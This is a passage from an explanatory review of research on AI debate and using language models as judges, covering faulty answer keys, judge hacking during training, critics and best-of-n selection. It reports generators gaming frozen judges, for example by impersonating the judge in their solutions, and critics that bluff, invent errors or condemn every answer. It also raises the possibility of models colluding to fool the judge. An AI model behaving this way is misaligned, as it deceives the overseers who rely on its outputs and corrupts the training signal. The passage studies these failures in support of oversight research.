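Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every judge who answers the question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose three judges each disagree with the key on 8% of questions. If 3% of the labels are wrong and the judges' other errors are independent, the measured correlation between their errors will still be 0.36. Hossain and colleagues tested their figure for the small models by changing up to 10% of the labels, and it hardly moved. However, those models disagreed with the key on more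 than a third of the questions, so a few bad labels would matter much less for them than for frontier models. Kohli's questions were also unusually open to dispute, because the key was the majority view of 100 people and the sample deliberately included many questions on which they disagreed.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found almost no benefit from voting among small models. They tested every possible panel of three from their five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The 0.06-point difference is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12 points. Laddha and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to judges making the same mistakes. Consistent with this, two of the winning panel's three members came from the Phi-4 family. Voting also added little to the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' model panels.

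More elaborate ways of counting votes don't solve the problem. Kohli tried methods that give better judges more weight, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges on a small set of trusted answers to see which mistakes they share. Running the disputed program may be more useful than getting another model's opinion, because its result doesn't depend on what the models learned in training.

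### When the answer key is wrong

Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer and asked them only whether a student model's solution matched it, so the study provides little evidence about judges who have to work out the truth for themselves. Even with the answer, the best judge got about one verdict in ten wrong. A person or program has to apply an answer key correctly, and the key itself can be wrong.

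Elasky and colleagues discovered this when they ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks in which automated tests decide whether a program is correct. In February 2026, they had reported that after a debate, judges accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the program, so debate seemed to make judges much worse. The transcripts suggested that many of these programs were correct and the tests were at fault.

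In one task, a program had to produce a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last day. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but the test failed them. In another task, the test required three files with the same name, which would have overwritten one another. A third test relied on a value that nobody had defined, so every program failed.

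The researchers then had language models review every task, using the debates as clues, and sent unclear cases for further review. The first pass flagged 646 tasks (57%). The most common problem was an ambiguous description (552 cases), followed by faulty tests (358) and tests so weak that a trivial program could pass (243). The final version changed 768 tasks and dropped four. These counts depend heavily on the models' judgement, and the researchers checked the first pass against a stronger model on only five transcripts. But the review independently found nine of the ten most-discussed problems that users had reported.

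The faulty tests probably explain part of the 90% figure. If 60 of the 100 programs that failed the tests were correct, a perfect judge would accept those 60 and appear to have a false acceptance rate of 60%. Faulty tests alone could produce the 90% figure only if nearly all the rejected programs were correct. Rerunning the experiment on the repaired tasks would show how much of the effect remains.

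Random errors in a key also hide differences between protocols. If a judge picks between two verdicts and the key is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

where *a* is the judge's true accuracy. With a key that is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a real improvement of 10 points looks like 8. This assumes that the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's. Elasky and colleagues worry that in debate they do, because a critic can truthfully say that a good program will fail the test. A judge who believes the critic then gets credit for rejecting a correct answer.

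Checking the key against several people's answers can catch many of these errors. For each question that Michael and colleagues used, three or five people with unlimited time had all chosen the answer in the key. But a few readers can misread an ambiguous question in the same way, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that the key is right.

Comparing answers with a correct answer key can also miss bad reasoning. In one of Elasky and colleagues' trial debates on mathematics, the generator assumed without proof that a certain sequence gave the largest possible ratio. The solution depended on this step, but the critic accepted it without checking and went on to check the arithmetic. The critic's approval still counted as correct because the final number matched the key.

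## Training models on the judge's verdicts

A judge that is accurate on a generator's current answers can still be a poor source of rewards for training it. Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of most wrong ones, but it accepts one unusual kind of wrong answer 95% of the time. Only four answers are of this kind, so the judge's verdicts are still right 86% of the time. If the generator is then trained with a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one, the unusual kind earns 0.95 on average and a right answer earns 0.90, so training favours the unusual kind. If the generator learns to produce it for every question, all its answers will be wrong and the judge will accept 95% of them.

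What the generator learns depends on the margin

P(judge accepts | answer is right) − P(judge accepts | answer is wrong)

In the example, this margin starts at about 0.69 and ends at −0.05, although the judge itself never changes.

### Judge hacking without a critic

Zhou measured this effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered grade-school word problems and judged its own answers without an answer key. Training favoured the answers the model had accepted over those it had rejected. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

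Accuracy was that low because Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training. This gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that makes few mistakes can raise its acceptance rate only slightly by getting wrong answers accepted.

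The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in the training. Zhou had a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model vote on each answer and counted it as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the training and 55% afterwards.

Requiring the judge to commit to its own final answer first, and to accept only answers that matched it, did work. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when a prompt only told it to recompute the solution. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems itself. Under the same rule, a judge would reject most right answers to problems it can't solve, so the method is least useful for those problems, which are the ones where people most need oversight.

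To study what determines how badly a judge gets hacked, Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges with up to 8 billion, in 12 model-judge pairs. In all 11 pairs with acceptance records, the judge accepted more answers over time. The trained model's accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, and in one pair it fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points, so the judge's verdicts caused that model's poor results. The smaller model made no clear gain under either reward.

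In all but one of these pairs, the judge was at least as large as the model it supervised. Judge hacking therefore doesn't require a judge that is weaker than the generator. Wang measured its depth as

(*f* − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₀)

where *f*₀ is the judge's false acceptance rate before training and *f* is the rate late in training. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be hacked less deeply (a correlation of −0.69). Size was a poor guide across model families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85.

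It's less clear whether the judge's lead over the generator matters in itself. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled by wrong answers 3.5 times sooner than the other judge. Wang had only 12 pairs, too few to separate the effect of the lead from that of the judge's own quality. None of the pairs had a judge clearly weaker than the generator.

### Early debate training on stories

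*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first encouraging result from debate training, on reading-comprehension questions. Researchers at New York University trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on people's verdicts from earlier experiments.

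The judge was 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted fewer and mostly repeated themselves. The consultants' new habits also worked less well on a different judge, which suggests the consultants had learned the first judge's weaknesses.

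Refutation seems to have contributed little, because the judge was just as accurate after one turn, when neither side had answered the other, as after two. The judge was also a much more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was not having the story, so better quotations may explain most of the gain.

### Adding a critic to the training

In the August 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the judge had access to all the information. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge was frozen, meaning it was not updated during the run. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

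One model played both the generator and the critic, with different prompts. Each debate went as follows:

1. The generator reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*.

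If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. These rewards don't depend on the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure what was happening. In the blog post about the work, they explain that only the generator's first answer would reach a user. The critic exists to make the generator's reward more accurate.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator had learned to add text that influenced the verdict without improving the mathematics, including passages that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge was frozen, this change must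 have come from the solutions it was reading.

With a critic, MCC held up for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on the correct answers gives a rough upper limit for what a judge could achieve. The critic therefore recovered

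(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. In absolute terms that is only 2 points, and the percentage is uncertain because the upper limit comes from a single run. If the true limit were at the bottom of its confidence interval, 75.9%, the same 2 points would be about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, since it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

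The 72.6% is the peak judge-only accuracy, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training to get it. Stability therefore matters more than the peak, because training for too long does little harm if accuracy levels off but a lot if it collapses.

Part of the stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. Both changes would delay judge hacking even if the critic were useless. A judge-only run at the lower rate would show how much of the delay comes from the critic.

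Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the generator began hacking sooner. Making the generator write numbered steps of limited length lowered its peak accuracy and made the subsequent decline worse.

The researchers also started some runs with a generator instructed to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instructions, with or without a critic, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and leave for future work the study of misbehaviour learned in training.

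### Critics that win too often

The critic's reward rises whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one. Kenton and colleagues chose this deliberately, comparing the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the generator's answers improve.

In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the generator has to write something that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic for going over. They believe that, with current models, the players will probably exploit the judge's flaws unless the rules restrict them in some way.

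A subtle error may take more than the 150 words allowed to explain. The limit also didn't make the critic honest. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but later it rarely confirmed one. Some of its objections pointed to steps that the generator had skipped. Others were quibbles over the wording of the problem, and these quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

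A further experiment suggests that the difficulty lies in persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained the critic with the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

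Another group's training runs in 2026 show what can happen when the critic wins too often. The generator and critic were both Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion parameters, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The generator's accuracy rose in every run, and with the weaker judge it rose more when there was a critic. But the judge's verdicts got worse, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the version where it spoke twice, it also learned to agree at first and then attack in its last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

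The margin described at the start of this section explains how the generator could improve while its judge deteriorated. If the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, most of its verdicts on right answers are mistaken, but a right answer still receives five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. The training method also compared the rewards for eight attempts at the same problem with their average, so a critic that lowered all eight equally would have had no effect. If a critic had made the two acceptance rates equal, the generator would have had nothing to learn from.

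The two projects differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Similar to a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad | The harder levels of MATH, an older and easier set |
| Accuracy at the start | Just under 67% | Close to the most it could score, before a length limit |
| Length limits | 50 to 150 words for critiques, none on private reasoning | 768 tokens for each passage, including private reasoning |
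| Judge | Smaller model from the same family | Smaller model from another company, or the original Qwen3-30B |
| Judge's verdicts | Held up much longer than without a critic | Got worse |
| Generator's accuracy | Rose and stayed near its peak | Rose |

Kenton and colleagues think the Qwen3 model had so little left to learn from these problems that the other team had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. If so, some of its improvement may have come from learning to reason within the limit. The other team also compared the protocols using one run of each, and put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the version without a critic.

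### Picking the best of many samples

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a substitute. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers then imitated training by giving more weight to whatever scored well.

They did this with a rule called best-of-*n*, which draws *n* samples and keeps the one the judge likes most. If the 50 solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), the chance of keeping the one with rank *k* is

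(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ

Each solution has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* = 1, but the judge's favourite has an 18% chance when *n* = 10, so researchers can use a larger *n* to approximate more training. They can use the same rule to select critiques that lower the generator's score and replies that raise it. This lets them strengthen one side without changing the other, which is hard to do when a single model plays both.

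The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, on 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong or got right only about half the time. With only a generator and the judge, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC puzzles but lowered it on programming problems, even though the judge's scores rose. Adding a critic removed this decline. Adding a reply from the generator raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

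Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference on average. An ordinary critic, which just followed its prompt, provided most of the benefit. Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, where they more often contained a test that the program failed.

In one of these, a program used an incorrect formula for the average time a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small trees and found no mismatch. In a stronger one, the critic pointed out that the formula gives 6 for a tree with a centre and two branches, and said the true value was 4. The judge was right to reject the program, but the calculation that persuaded it was also wrong, because the true value is 5.

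Arcadia Alignment's result appears to conflict with a preliminary finding by Kenton and colleagues that debates with a fixed critic worked no better than the judge alone. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. However, best-of-*n* and training put different amounts of pressure on the critic. Best-of-*n* treats each question separately, so a trick that gets past the critic on one question has no effect on the next. During training, the generator can learn a trick on one question and reuse it on others.

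There is some evidence that tricks carry over in this way. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between the generator's reward on training problems and its reward on new problems was smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from the correct answers. This suggests that learning to convince the judge transfers to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. A fixed critic could therefore look adequate in Arcadia Alignment's experiments and fail after thousands of training steps. Arcadia Alignment says that its method can't detect general tricks of this kind, and regards the value of a stronger critic as an open question.

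### When a reply is worth having

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it would have trouble solving the problems alone. Hacking then happened faster. Adding a critic slowed it, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. The generator with a reply became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a reply had no apparent advantage.

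Replies made no measurable difference to verdicts in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. This was probably because the critics, which had no debate training and were free to agree, seldom objected to a right answer, so replies had little to correct. In the weaker-judge runs, by contrast, the critic had learned to bluff, often by misquoting the solution or inventing errors. These claims easily swayed the judge when they went unanswered.

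This also fits Arcadia Alignment's results. Its critic was also untrained, but its prompt forbade it to concede, so it raised a false objection to every right answer. Replies helped on two of the three kinds of task.

In the transcripts, the critic behaved much the same whether or not the generator could reply, which gives little support to the idea that a reply also helps by discouraging the critic from bluffing. The generator responded with emphatic language and accusations of its own. The judge's reasoning did improve, with the judge paying more attention to the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues treat this as only tentative support for longer debates, since neither side learned to argue as they had hoped.

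The order of speeches also matters, because a debater cannot rebut an attack made after its final reply, as happened in the longer Qwen3 debates. Two suggested fixes are to have both sides write their closing statements at the same time, or to penalise the critic when the generator shows that an objection is baseless.

### Why an opponent helps

An opponent could improve training by helping the judge settle questions it couldn't settle otherwise, as in the proofs, or simply by keeping the generator away from the judge's blind spots. An August 2026 experiment with images was designed to distinguish these effects. It used a version of the game that Irving and colleagues had played with handwritten digits.

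Each picture had 36 squares, and the judge saw four of them. In consultancy, one player named what the picture showed and chose all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of them. A search program, not a language model, chose the moves for both players, so the researchers could set how thoroughly each side searched. They used three collections of pictures, each in two versions.

The first judge was a small image classifier that was trained on randomly chosen squares and then kept fixed. As the consultant searched harder, accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the pictures. With an opponent, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its starting level. The mathematics runs showed the same pattern.

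But even at its best, debate was less than 3 points ahead of a much simpler method, which averaged the judge's opinions over every possible choice of four squares. The researchers then trained new judges on the games, so that each judge could learn how the players chose their evidence. With these judges, consultancy and debate did about equally well. On handwritten digits, for example, the first player's answer was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 94.1% in the best version of debate.

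In this game, the opponent seems to have helped mainly by steering play away from the rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge. That would still be useful in training, where avoiding those combinations is much of the problem, but it doesn't support the hope that debate lets a judge supervise answers far beyond its own ability.

Results from pictures may not apply well to other subjects. A judge can usually learn something about a digit from a few random squares of the image, but almost nothing about whether a long proof is valid from a few random lines. The players also couldn't give explanations, which a judge with limited ability would need most.

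### Beyond checkable answers

Nearly all the evidence about judge hacking comes from tasks whose answers software can check. The intended uses are tasks like open-ended research or long summaries, where Kenton and colleagues expect it to be harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones. They suggest testing debate on such tasks with small models and using a stronger model, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth. The stronger model's mistakes would limit what the test could detect.

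Even in mathematics, the accuracy figures cover only final answers, so they don't show whether the generator's explanations became more trustworthy.

The main result also comes from a judge and a generator with similar designs and training. A person supervising a much more capable system might have quite different weaknesses from those of a model judge. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers may well use one generation of models to judge the next, which would make their setup realistic. Any blind spots that related models share would then matter more.

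Debate training also depends on both sides trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that already somewhat misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, and they propose starting the training before that is likely. Their word limits may also need revisiting because newer models have superseded both Gemini 2.5 models. A limit that balanced this critic and judge may be too loose for a more persuasive critic or needlessly strict for a better judge.
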